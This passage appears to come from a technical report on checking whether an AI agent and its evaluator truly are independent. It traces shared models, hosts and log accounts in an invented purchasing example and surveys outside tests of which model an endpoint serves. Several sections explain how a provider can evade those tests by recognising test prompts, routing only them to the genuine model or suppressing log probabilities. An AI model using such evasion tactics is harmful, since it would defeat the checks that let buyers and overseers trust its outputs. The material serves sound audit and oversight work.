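The buyer of A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 knows that two unrelated companies sell them, but this doesn't show that B-Check 2 is a fully independent checker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, cites an engineering standard, IEEE 1012, under which a fully independent checker is separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially. Company B has its own managers and budget, but its technical independence is still in question. The paper argues that people have to measure independence on the pair, because an organisation chart doesn't show it.

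### The procedure

A trace produces a graph, which you can keep in a spreadsheet. Each node is a service, a model, a company or an account, and each link shows that one node depends on another.

1. List every service on the agent's path, from the program that sends the request to the place where the logs end up. Do the same for the evaluator, including the evidence it reads and the channel that carries its verdict back.
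2. Link each service to its operator, updater, administrator and supplier.
3. Go upstream. Treat each of those companies as a customer and list the services it needs to do its part. Repeat this for whatever turns up.
4. Find the nodes that both paths reach. One model or host may appear under two names, so match nodes by what they are.
5. For each common node, work out what happens to the agent and to the evaluator if the node stops, changes, gives wrong answers, becomes unavailable to them for good, or falls under an attacker's control.
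6. Mark every unknown as possibly shared, and treat it as a common node until somebody shows otherwise.

People tend to list the services they remember, so the first list is usually too short. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest comparing it with the login system, the gateway's settings and the secret store, a program that keeps passwords and keys. If the secret store holds a key for a provider that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete. They also record who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, and check the answers against contracts and payment records. A monthly payment to a hosting company that nobody mentioned is worth investigating.

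A service's active settings matter more than its advertised ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a software package may load fewer rules than its name and version imply. If B advertises a fraud filter, the buyer should ask B to show that the filter is on.

Tracing dependencies upstream has no natural end, because every data centre needs electricity and every power company needs computers. It is sensible to stop where a failure would no longer affect an order, or where nobody will answer the question. In the second case, the node is recorded as possibly shared, which also gives A and B a reason to answer.

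The buyer can do all of this with documents, questions to A and B, and systems it has the right to inspect. Intercepting a product's traffic, which is how Composer 2's base model was discovered, may break the terms of use. The buyer can instead e-mail A to ask which base model it uses.

### What the evidence can establish

No single source covers all four roles. In the table, a certificate is a signed file with which a server proves its name.

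| Role | Evidence | What it can show | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Contracts and lists of subprocessors | Which companies may handle the data | Doesn't show who handled a given request, and may stop at direct suppliers |
| Operator | Name records, certificates and network ownership | Who controls the address and whose machine answers first | That machine may belong to a gateway or content-delivery network |
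| Operator | Status pages that cite an upstream provider | A dependency that caused a real failure | Appears only after a failure, and the provider may stay unnamed |
| Updater | Response fields and model identifiers | Which model name came back with one answer | The name can stay the same when the model changes |
| Updater | Contract terms on changes, and changelogs | Who promises to announce which changes | Small changes may go unannounced |
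| Administrator | Cloud account and login settings | Who can suspend, reconfigure or delete a service | The buyer can inspect only its own accounts |
| Administrator | Suspension clauses and bills | Who can cut off a customer, and for what | The bill may come from a reseller |
| Supplier | Model cards and licences | The base model and its maker | A seller may leave out the base, or give only its own name for it |

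Lists of subprocessors are the easiest of these to find, but also the easiest to misread. They exist because of data-protection rules, so they cover firms that handle data. If M's maker published M's weights and A downloaded them, the maker handles none of A's data and need not appear on A's list. The maker's absence from the list is therefore little evidence that A doesn't use its model.

The buyer needs both documents and technical records, because a contract sets out what may happen to every request, while a response field records what did happen to a single one. If B's documents list one host and its routing records list two, either the documents are out of date or the gateway is sending orders somewhere B never agreed to. The buyer should find out which before tracing further upstream.

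Every record also needs a note of what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask that it state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. They cite a company that checked 298 web pages whose content had changed and found that 294 still had the same length, so checking length alone would have missed nearly all the changes. For B's gateway, the note might say that the record covers all requests in four weeks of March except those answered from a cache. The record would then provide no evidence about April or the cached answers.

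### The invented example, traced

The buyer starts with Company A. A's contract names a hosting company, H, as a subprocessor. The label lists the model only as A-Buyer 3, but a licence notice in the documentation credits a model called M. A confirms in writing that A-Buyer 3 is M under another name, with no further training.

B's documents name a gateway but none of the models or hosts behind it. At the buyer's request, B turns on the gateway's routing record for four weeks. The record shows that the gateway sends 70% of B-Check 2's requests to M on host H and 30% to N, an unrelated model from another maker, on host K. B uses the label "B-Check 2" for whichever model the gateway picks.

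Last, the buyer checks its own cloud settings and finds that both products write their logs to the same account, which the buyer opened for the agent and reused for the evaluator because that was convenient.

In words, the graph looks like this:

- The agent's path runs from A's program to model M on host H, and its records go to the buyer's log account.
- The evaluator's path runs from B's program to the gateway. There it divides, with 70% of requests going to M on H and 30% to N on K. Its records go to the same log account.

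The next table applies the fifth step, with one or two kinds of failure for each node.

| Node | Failure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | An update makes it overlook missing delivery dates | Every order is at risk | 70% of checks are at risk |
| Host H | Outage | Stops | 70% of checks fail, unless the gateway resends them to K |
| Buyer's log account | Somebody deletes it | Keeps ordering but loses its records | Keeps judging but loses its records |
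| Gateway | Outage | None | All checks stop |
| Model N or host K | Error or outage | None | 30% of checks are at risk |

M, H and the log account can each defeat both paths alone. Whoever updates M can make it fail, the company that runs H can make H fail, and the buyer's own administrator can make the log account fail. These three services and the three parties behind them make six nodes, and none of them appears on either label.

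M and H can defeat the agent on every order and the evaluator on 70% of them, while losing the log account would leave both products running without a record of what they did. If B-Check 2 also read the agent's log as evidence for its verdicts, deleting the account would damage the check too.

Sending 30% of orders to N adds less protection than it seems to, because only one model judges each order and N doesn't recheck M's verdicts. Any given order has a 70% chance that the agent and its evaluator used the same model on the same host. As with a fallback, that chance may be higher for some kinds of order than for others.

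The gateway isn't on the list of six because A's agent never uses it, but its routing determines how much separation the buyer gets. A price cut at H could be enough to end the independent 30%. Because the trace is out of date as soon as the routing changes, the buyer should regularly ask B for the routing record.

Some entries are still blank. Suppose K won't name the company whose building it rents. The buyer has to mark that building as one H may also use, and for outages this unknown is worse than any of the six known nodes. If H and K were in the same building, a power failure there would stop the agent and every check, because resending requests from H to K would no longer help.

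This has long been a known weakness of cloud services. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) described a hypothetical application that kept copies of its data with two storage companies, each with several sites and separate network connections. Both companies relied on the same third company, and their private contracts hid this from the application's owner. In a real case described by Zhai (2015) in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, a storm in Dublin knocked out a local power source and its backup generator, and both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region were unavailable for many hours.

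### Comparing providers that won't show their records

H and K could settle the question by comparing lists of their dependencies, but cloud companies usually keep those lists secret. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014) proposed a system called INDaaS to deal with this problem in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. Zhai's thesis extends the work and describes the system in detail.

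INDaaS uses data on network routes, hardware, and software packages and their dependencies. Programs on each provider's machines collect the data and convert it to a common format. The next step depends on whether anyone is allowed to see all of the data.

If one trusted auditor can see everything, INDaaS builds a graph much like the one above and searches it for risk groups. A risk group is a set of components that would bring the service down if they all failed together. A service with two copies should have no risk group smaller than two, because a group of one is a single point of failure.

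Zhai tried this on a small cloud of four servers and four switches, with a storage service running on two virtual machines for safety. INDaaS reported two risk groups of size one, a server and a switch. The cloud's software had placed both virtual machines on the same server because it picked at random among the least busy ones. In another test, based on the layout of a real data centre, only 27 of the 190 ways to place two copies of a service avoided an unexpected common dependency, so a random choice had a 14% chance of avoiding one.

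Rival companies won't usually agree on an auditor who sees everything. For them, INDaaS has a private mode that reveals only how much their lists overlap. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, which for two lists S₁ and S₂ is

J = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

The score is the number of components that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct components across the two lists. It ranges from 0, when the lists have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical.

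To calculate it, each provider gives its components standard names, such as a router's network address or a package's name and version. It then encrypts every name with its own key, shuffles the list and passes it to the next provider, which encrypts and shuffles it again. The encryption gives the same result whatever order the providers apply their keys in, so once every provider has encrypted every list, a component that two providers share looks the same on both lists. The providers can count the matches but can't read each other's names.

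Zhai demonstrated the private mode with four storage programs, each representing a different cloud. MongoDB and CouchDB had the least in common, with a score of 0.14, and Riak and MongoDB had the most, with 0.51. No cloud company took part, so the test shows that the method can rank alternatives but doesn't measure how independent the big clouds are.

The invented example shows what the score leaves out. The agent depends on M, H and the log account. The evaluator depends on those three and on the gateway, N and K. They share three of six components, so

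J = 3 / 6 = 0.5

The Jaccard score counts every component equally, although one shared power supply can matter more than a hundred shared software packages. The score would still be 0.5 if the gateway sent only 1% of requests to M. If B added three more models that it hardly ever used, the score would fall to 3/9, or 0.33, although M and H could do just as much harm as before. The score also doesn't show which components are shared, so the buyer can use it to choose a different pair of providers but not to plan for the failure of a particular node.

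Matching by name and version can also miss a shared bug, because INDaaS would count two neighbouring versions of a package as different components even if both contained it.

Zhai acknowledges further limits. The software data is static, so it misses faults that arise from how programs interact while running. Some dependencies are outside the providers' control or knowledge. A fire in a Baltimore tunnel in 2001 significantly affected internet traffic because many fibre-optic cables ran through it, and a provider might not know which tunnel its cables use. A provider could also leave components off its list to look more independent. Zhai suggests using trusted hardware to check that providers follow the procedure, or having them sign and keep their lists for occasional inspection.

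An audit before launch also goes out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that INDaaS can't find causes that later updates introduce, and proposes repeating the check at each important change. That advice suits AI products, since a provider can change a model between orders. Zhai called INDaaS a proof of concept that would need more work before real use. INDaaS collected data on routers and packages, so a version for AI products would have to add models, filters and gateways.

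### What suppliers have to disclose

None of the rules below gives an ordinary buyer a right to see the whole dependency graph. Most of the information the rules require goes to a regulator or to a company further up the chain.

| Rule | Who discloses what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 28(3) | Financial firms give regulators a register of their technology contracts | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
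| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models document them for companies that build on them | Applies since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, have them keep automatic logs | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements list software components in their technical documentation | Main duties from 11 December 2027 |
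| G7 component list for AI | Suppliers describe models, data, infrastructure and outside services | Voluntary, published May 2026 |

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, comes closest to requiring a trace. It requires the financial firm to keep a register, using information the firm has to get from its suppliers. The register covers all the firm's contracts for information and communication technology services, as Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, explains in *DORA* (2026). The register's templates, which Glama reproduces, give direct suppliers rank 1 and subcontractors higher numbers.

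If the buyer in the example were a bank and its register covered the whole chain, H would appear twice, at rank 2 behind A and at rank 3 behind B's gateway. Sorting the register by company name would reveal the common host. M's maker might not appear if it had only licensed the model's weights.

European supervisors use the registers in much this way across the whole financial sector. They collected registers in 2025 and used them to identify the technology providers that matter most, according to *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*, a notice from the Belgian regulator FSMA. Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers* dates the first list of these providers to 18 November 2025. A buyer can check whether H is on that list, but its listing doesn't show that A and B both use H.

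The registers have weaknesses as evidence. They describe the position on 31 December of the previous year, according to the Austrian regulator FMA's page *DORA*, whereas B's gateway chooses a host for each request. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* also announced an extra European review of the 2026 registers because of concerns about data quality, and some firms might have had to resubmit theirs. In Belgium, only a limited number of firms had to submit data in 2026.

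Under Article 53 and Annex XII of the AI Act, a model's maker must tell companies that build the model into their own AI systems about its capabilities and limits, its architecture, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. If M falls under the rule, A and B are both entitled to this information. The buyer isn't entitled to it, because it buys finished products, so it has to ask A and B to pass on what they know. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they count as posing systemic risk, so some of the models most often resold under new names may come without this documentation. The annex also doesn't require the maker to say who hosts the model for A or B.

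The Act's duties for high-risk systems probably won't help this buyer either, because the Act lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, but not purchasing. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the EU postponed those duties in June 2026, and that the Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require the logs to reveal tampering. So even where the logging duty applies, an administrator could alter the logs in the example's shared account without leaving a trace.

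Component lists are the most promising development for tracing. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the parts of a program much as a food label lists ingredients. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an SBOM for AI. The list has seven parts, and several entries match nodes in the graph:

- the companies that trained or fine-tuned the model
- its lineage, including any model it was fine-tuned or distilled from
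- a hash, or checksum, of its weights
- the outside services that the system calls through an API
- the software and hardware it needs to run.

If A and B had both supplied such a list, the buyer would have found M without searching licence notices. Equal hashes are strong evidence that two products use the same weights, but different hashes prove very little because changing a single number in the file changes the hash. Composer 2's hash, for example, would not match Kimi K2.5's. Under the guidance, anyone who lists a model without access to its weights should enter the hash as unknown, as B would have to do for any model it rents.

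The G7 list has no entry for who administers the accounts or what share of requests goes to each model. B could therefore fill in every field, naming both M and N, without disclosing that 70% of its checks run on M.

It is also voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Whether suppliers produce such lists may depend on whether customers ask for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) examines both the supply of these lists and the demand for them.

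CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also published updated guidance on ordinary software lists with partners from several countries on 29 July 2026. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) says that whoever compiles a list should include the components of components, with no minimum depth, and state whether each missing entry is unknown or withheld. The same distinction is useful in a trace. If K doesn't know who supplies its building's power, the buyer can help it find out. If K knows and won't say, the buyer can ask for the answer under a confidentiality agreement or choose another host.

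CISA leaves extra requirements for cloud services and AI to later work, partly because cloud software changes so often that a new list for every version could overwhelm both sides. Until there are rules, the buyer's best tool is a contract that requires A and B to supply the G7 entries, a monthly routing record and the names of everyone who can suspend or delete the service, and to mark each gap as unknown or withheld.

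## Testing from outside which model an endpoint serves

The trace of A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 depends heavily on what A and B chose to disclose, such as A's statement that its product is model M under another name. The buyer can check some of this from outside by sending prompts to an endpoint and analysing the answers. Such tests can address three questions, and each needs a different comparison:

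| Question | What the tester compares the endpoint with | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the named model? | A trusted copy of that model | Does host H really serve M? |
| Has it changed since last time? | The same endpoint's earlier answers | Did somebody alter M in March? |
| Do two endpoints serve the same model? | The other endpoint | Do the agent and the evaluator both use M? |

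Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An endpoint could serve the same wrong model all year and pass every test for change, and two endpoints could match each other even if neither serves the model it advertises.

These tests can't identify who operates or administers an endpoint. Their results depend on whatever shapes the text, including the weights, settings, system prompt and serving software. A model would give much the same answers if a different operator ran it, and changing who has the right to delete the account wouldn't affect the answers at all. Different answers don't prove that there are two operators either, because one host can run the same model with two sets of settings.

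### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compares collections of answers, because models choose tokens partly at random and comparing one answer with another is of little use. It uses a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of results could have come from the same source.

In the main set-up, the researchers took 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They collected an average of ten continuations per passage from the endpoint and ten from a reference copy of the model, or about 250 from each.

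They then measured how alike the answers were. For any two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the two collections is

distance = (average matches within the endpoint's answers) + (average matches within the reference's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

Suppose two answers from the same side match in 6 positions on average. If answers from opposite sides also match in 6, the distance is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. If they match in only 5, the distance is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2.

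Some distance will appear by chance even if the models are identical. To allow for this, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and measure the distance between them. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as the original one, the two sources probably differ. This test uses the same logic as the tests for a common ancestor, but it needs only text rather than the models' weights.

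When the tester could see individual tokens, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were lower numerical precision and watermarking, which leaves a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Many APIs return only text, which has to be compared character by character, and this is harder. Under those conditions, the test always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, so a host that lowered precision moderately to save money would usually pass.

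In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies. Although they accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as faithful, 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the code is public, so others can repeat the test. The paper discloses that co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

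An endpoint can fail the test even if the host hasn't swapped the model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied than the reference's, which a different randomness setting could cause. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distance and differences in accuracy on a programming test. If B learned that H's copy of M differed from the reference, it would still have to test whether that copy was worse at checking orders.

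### Tracking log probabilities

The same test can show whether an endpoint has changed, if the tester uses the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference, but collecting hundreds of answers every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which uses the log probabilities that some APIs return along with the text.

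A token's log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. This is 0 for a certain token and further below 0 for less likely ones. The method works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Repeat this N times.
2. Collect another N responses later, or from a second endpoint.
3. For each candidate token, calculate its average log probability in each batch. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, because the missing token can't have ranked higher.
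4. Find the gap between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps over all *n* tokens. This gives the test statistic, S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|.
5. Shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups many times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 last week and average −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1 today. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. Whether that is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates, which the shuffles measure. It fluctuates somewhat even with fixed weights, because a server processes each request together with other customers' requests, and successive requests may reach different processors.

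To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of further training. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
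|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is small and could be due to chance, since the two confidence intervals overlap. The difference in cost is certain. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper, partly because the alterations tested here are much smaller.

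The low cost allowed the researchers to monitor 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the next day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
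|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights. OpenAI's result is reassuring about its pinned versions, because at the study's average rate its endpoints would have shown about six changes over their combined 6.9 years of monitoring. But the high threshold could have hidden smaller changes.

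No provider confirmed any of the changes. Of the four the researchers contacted, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one alert was probably trivial. At Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. The method can't identify which of many possible causes produced an alert, so it can't distinguish a change like this from a new model.

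A gateway can also cause a false alarm. B's gateway sends 70% of requests to M and 30% to N, so a batch of responses would mix the two. If a price cut moved the split to 90% and 10%, the averages would shift even though neither model had changed. To avoid this, B would have to send its test requests to one named host at a time.

The method also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. Endpoints can also stop supporting the method. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which blocked the method's one-token requests.

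### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Most endpoints therefore need a test that uses only text. In their later paper on token-efficient change detection, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response. They call these prompts border inputs and the method B3IT.

Border inputs are sensitive because of a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A model gives each token a score, and if two tokens lead the rest, the odds between them are

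p₁ / p₂ = exp((score₁ − score₂) / temperature)

Suppose the two scores are tied and a small change to the model raises the first by 0.001. At temperature 1, the first token's share rises from 50% to about 50.03%, which would take millions of requests to detect. At temperature 0.0001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. On an ordinary prompt, where one token is well ahead, a low temperature instead hides the change from the tester, because the model picks the leading token every time both before and after it.

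Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round their numbers, and small variations between requests can decide a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later ask for three more answers to each. If both tokens are still equally likely, the three answers will be identical one time in four, so identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. This would happen on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

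The researchers tested 131 endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hide the model's reasoning, which includes the first token.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

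Border inputs also help somewhat with the third question. Endpoints that serve the same model at different providers tend to share border inputs, with an odds ratio of 2.40, compared with 1.07 for endpoints serving different models (1 would mean no association). If the agent's endpoint and the evaluator's shared many border inputs, that would be a reason to ask A and B whether the two endpoints serve the same model. A few matches could easily be coincidence.

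### An audit of unofficial resellers

Tracking an endpoint over time can't reveal that it served the wrong model from the start. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong models among unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the makers don't offer them. These resellers use their own credentials and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, so some published results about a named model may describe a different one.

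They tested eight models at each of three of the services, 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds which known model's answers are closest. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a model other than the one on sale. Three more endpoints matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from that model's. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of these resellers charged the official GPT-5 price.

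Not all the failures suggest a cheaper substitute. LLMmap matched one reseller's GPT-5-mini to the larger GPT-5, and two sellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. These matches could be the result of odd routing decisions or LLMmap errors.

Zhang and colleagues write that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that it doesn't show what the reseller intended. They don't extend the 45.83% to the 14 services they didn't test. To check their tools, they built six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of its samples from endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. If LLMmap's false-alarm rate were the same in the market, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce about one failure, so error alone is unlikely to explain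 the 11 found.

An endpoint could pass the fingerprint test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model at all three resellers, but through them it answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A buyer who checked only whether H serves M could miss a similar drop in the evaluator's quality.

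Other tests for resellers have better reported results. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official API by testing the limits of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms when the reseller and the official API served the same model.

### Testing which tools a model chooses

When a model calls a tool, some serving systems return only the call and drop the accompanying text, so there may be no text to analyse. Sellers also add their own system prompts, which change the wording of answers even if the endpoint serves the right model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the tools that models choose.

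The test has 20 situations, each with several tools that would do the job equally well. For example, a model asked to schedule a meeting might choose among three calendar tools with different names. The request favours none of them, their descriptions are similar in length, and their order changes at random. Models still choose some tools more often than others, probably because of their training. The tester repeats each situation 50 times at both endpoints and calculates how often each endpoint chose each tool. The distance between the endpoints is the sum of the squared differences between these shares. To estimate how large a distance chance would produce, the tester shuffles the choices between the endpoints within each situation.

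AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of the 36 open-weight models the researchers compared, and it raised no false alarm when they compared a model with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well on those comparisons. AgentProv did better when the researchers added system prompts to five models without changing the models themselves. It wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for a third test, RUT.

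A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 both use M, but with instructions to buy in the first and to object in the second, so a test of wording would probably identify them as two different models. A test of tool choice is more likely to show that they share a model, though instructions this different might also affect which tools M chooses. The buyer would need the sellers' help to run that test, because A's program controls which tools the agent's model sees.

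To verify a named model, Wang and colleagues need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the tester can run a copy. For a closed model, the tester can use the maker's own API to check a reseller, but has nothing to compare the maker's API with if that is in doubt.

### Providers that try to pass the test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that no software-only method reliably detects a provider that swaps models and tries to hide it. The text classifiers they trained to tell a model from its 8-bit copy were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When a simulated provider sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing flagged it about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log probabilities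 gave a stronger signal, but a provider can stop returning them.

The methods in the tracking papers can detect a single step of further training for $0.14 to $2.20 a year, which seems to contradict this, but they assume that the provider isn't trying to deceive the tester. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could recognise their requests and keep the answers constant, and a lone "x" sent every hour would be easy to spot. They reply that such a trick would probably leave inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update. That reply is reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but less convincing for the unofficial resellers, since individuals with no transparent identity run 15 of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues found.

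Tracking suits the changes that B is most likely to meet, such as Anthropic's serving faults of 2025, because the provider is not trying to hide them. If a seller has a reason to cheat, B should send new prompts that look like real orders, at irregular times. Passing this test would still be only weak evidence that the seller is honest.

Newer work has made it harder for hosts to substitute another model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the problem that honest hosts also differ in temperature, repetition penalties, and default prompts. After the company adjusted Model Equality Testing and RUT to tolerate those differences, neither detected a host that diverted 10% of 200 requests.

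API-TAIL measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It first adjusts a single temperature for the whole batch, which absorbs most legitimate differences in settings. It then raises an alarm if too many answers remain very surprising. On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It detected nothing in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. Yet it detected that same release 69% of the time when it came from another host. The tester needs the claimed model's weights to run the calculation.

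*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) goes further and estimates what fraction of requests a gateway diverts, using only the text. A buyer could use this estimate to check B's claim that 30% of its orders go to N. Both methods address a provider that diverts requests at random, but they don't solve the problem Cai and colleagues raised of a provider that can recognise the test.

### Attestation

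The solution Cai and colleagues propose is attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software, and in some designs which model, is running. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current equipment. When the protected area starts, the main processor calculates a measurement of the software loaded into it and signs the measurement with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The graphics processor, which does most of a model's arithmetic, starts in a protected state and produces its own report. The customer's software checks both the measurement and the report, and the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only if the checks succeed. Prompts,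 answers and weights then stay protected while the machine processes them.

A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware started particular software. It shows which model is running only if the measurement also covers the weights and the customer has a trustworthy record of the expected result. Cai and colleagues note that this requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute model checksums. If A and B both supplied such evidence and their weights had matching checksums, the buyer would have a much firmer answer to the third question than any test of output text can give.

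Attestation doesn't show whether the model judges orders well or who can suspend the account. A gateway in front of the protected machine could still send some requests elsewhere unless the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. The customer also relies on the chip maker instead of the host's honesty, so two products attested by the same maker's chips would share one more supplier.

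The cost in speed is modest. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 processor with and without protection:

| | One request at a time | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay before the first token | 9% | 16% |
| Loss of total output | 15% | 3% |

A commercial host normally serves many customers at once, so the right-hand column is closer to its situation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports an overhead of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Mathematical proofs that a model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one leading method takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

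The bigger obstacle is that the main model providers don't offer attestation with their APIs. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, finds that Google Cloud, AWS and NVIDIA sell the necessary parts to customers who rent machines, but that neither Google's Gemini service nor Amazon Bedrock extends that protection to model requests. It also finds that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such protection. It estimates that providers could adapt their existing equipment within two or three years if a regulator required it.

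Until then, a company that rents Claude or GPT through the usual APIs has to rely on contracts and outside tests. B could get attestation for an open-weight model by running it on rented protected machines, but it would then operate its own evaluator and have to maintain the serving software that a host now maintains.

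## How much protection a second check loses when components are shared

If a trace or an outside test has established that A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 run on the same model, the evaluator will still catch some of the agent's mistakes. The number it catches depends on how often the two products miss the same fault.

### Two checks that each miss one fault in ten

The agent is the first check, because it should reject a bad quotation without help, and the evaluator is the second. If each misses a tenth of all faults, the share that gets past both lies between 1%, for independent misses, and 10%, for identical ones. One formula covers the whole range:

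P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

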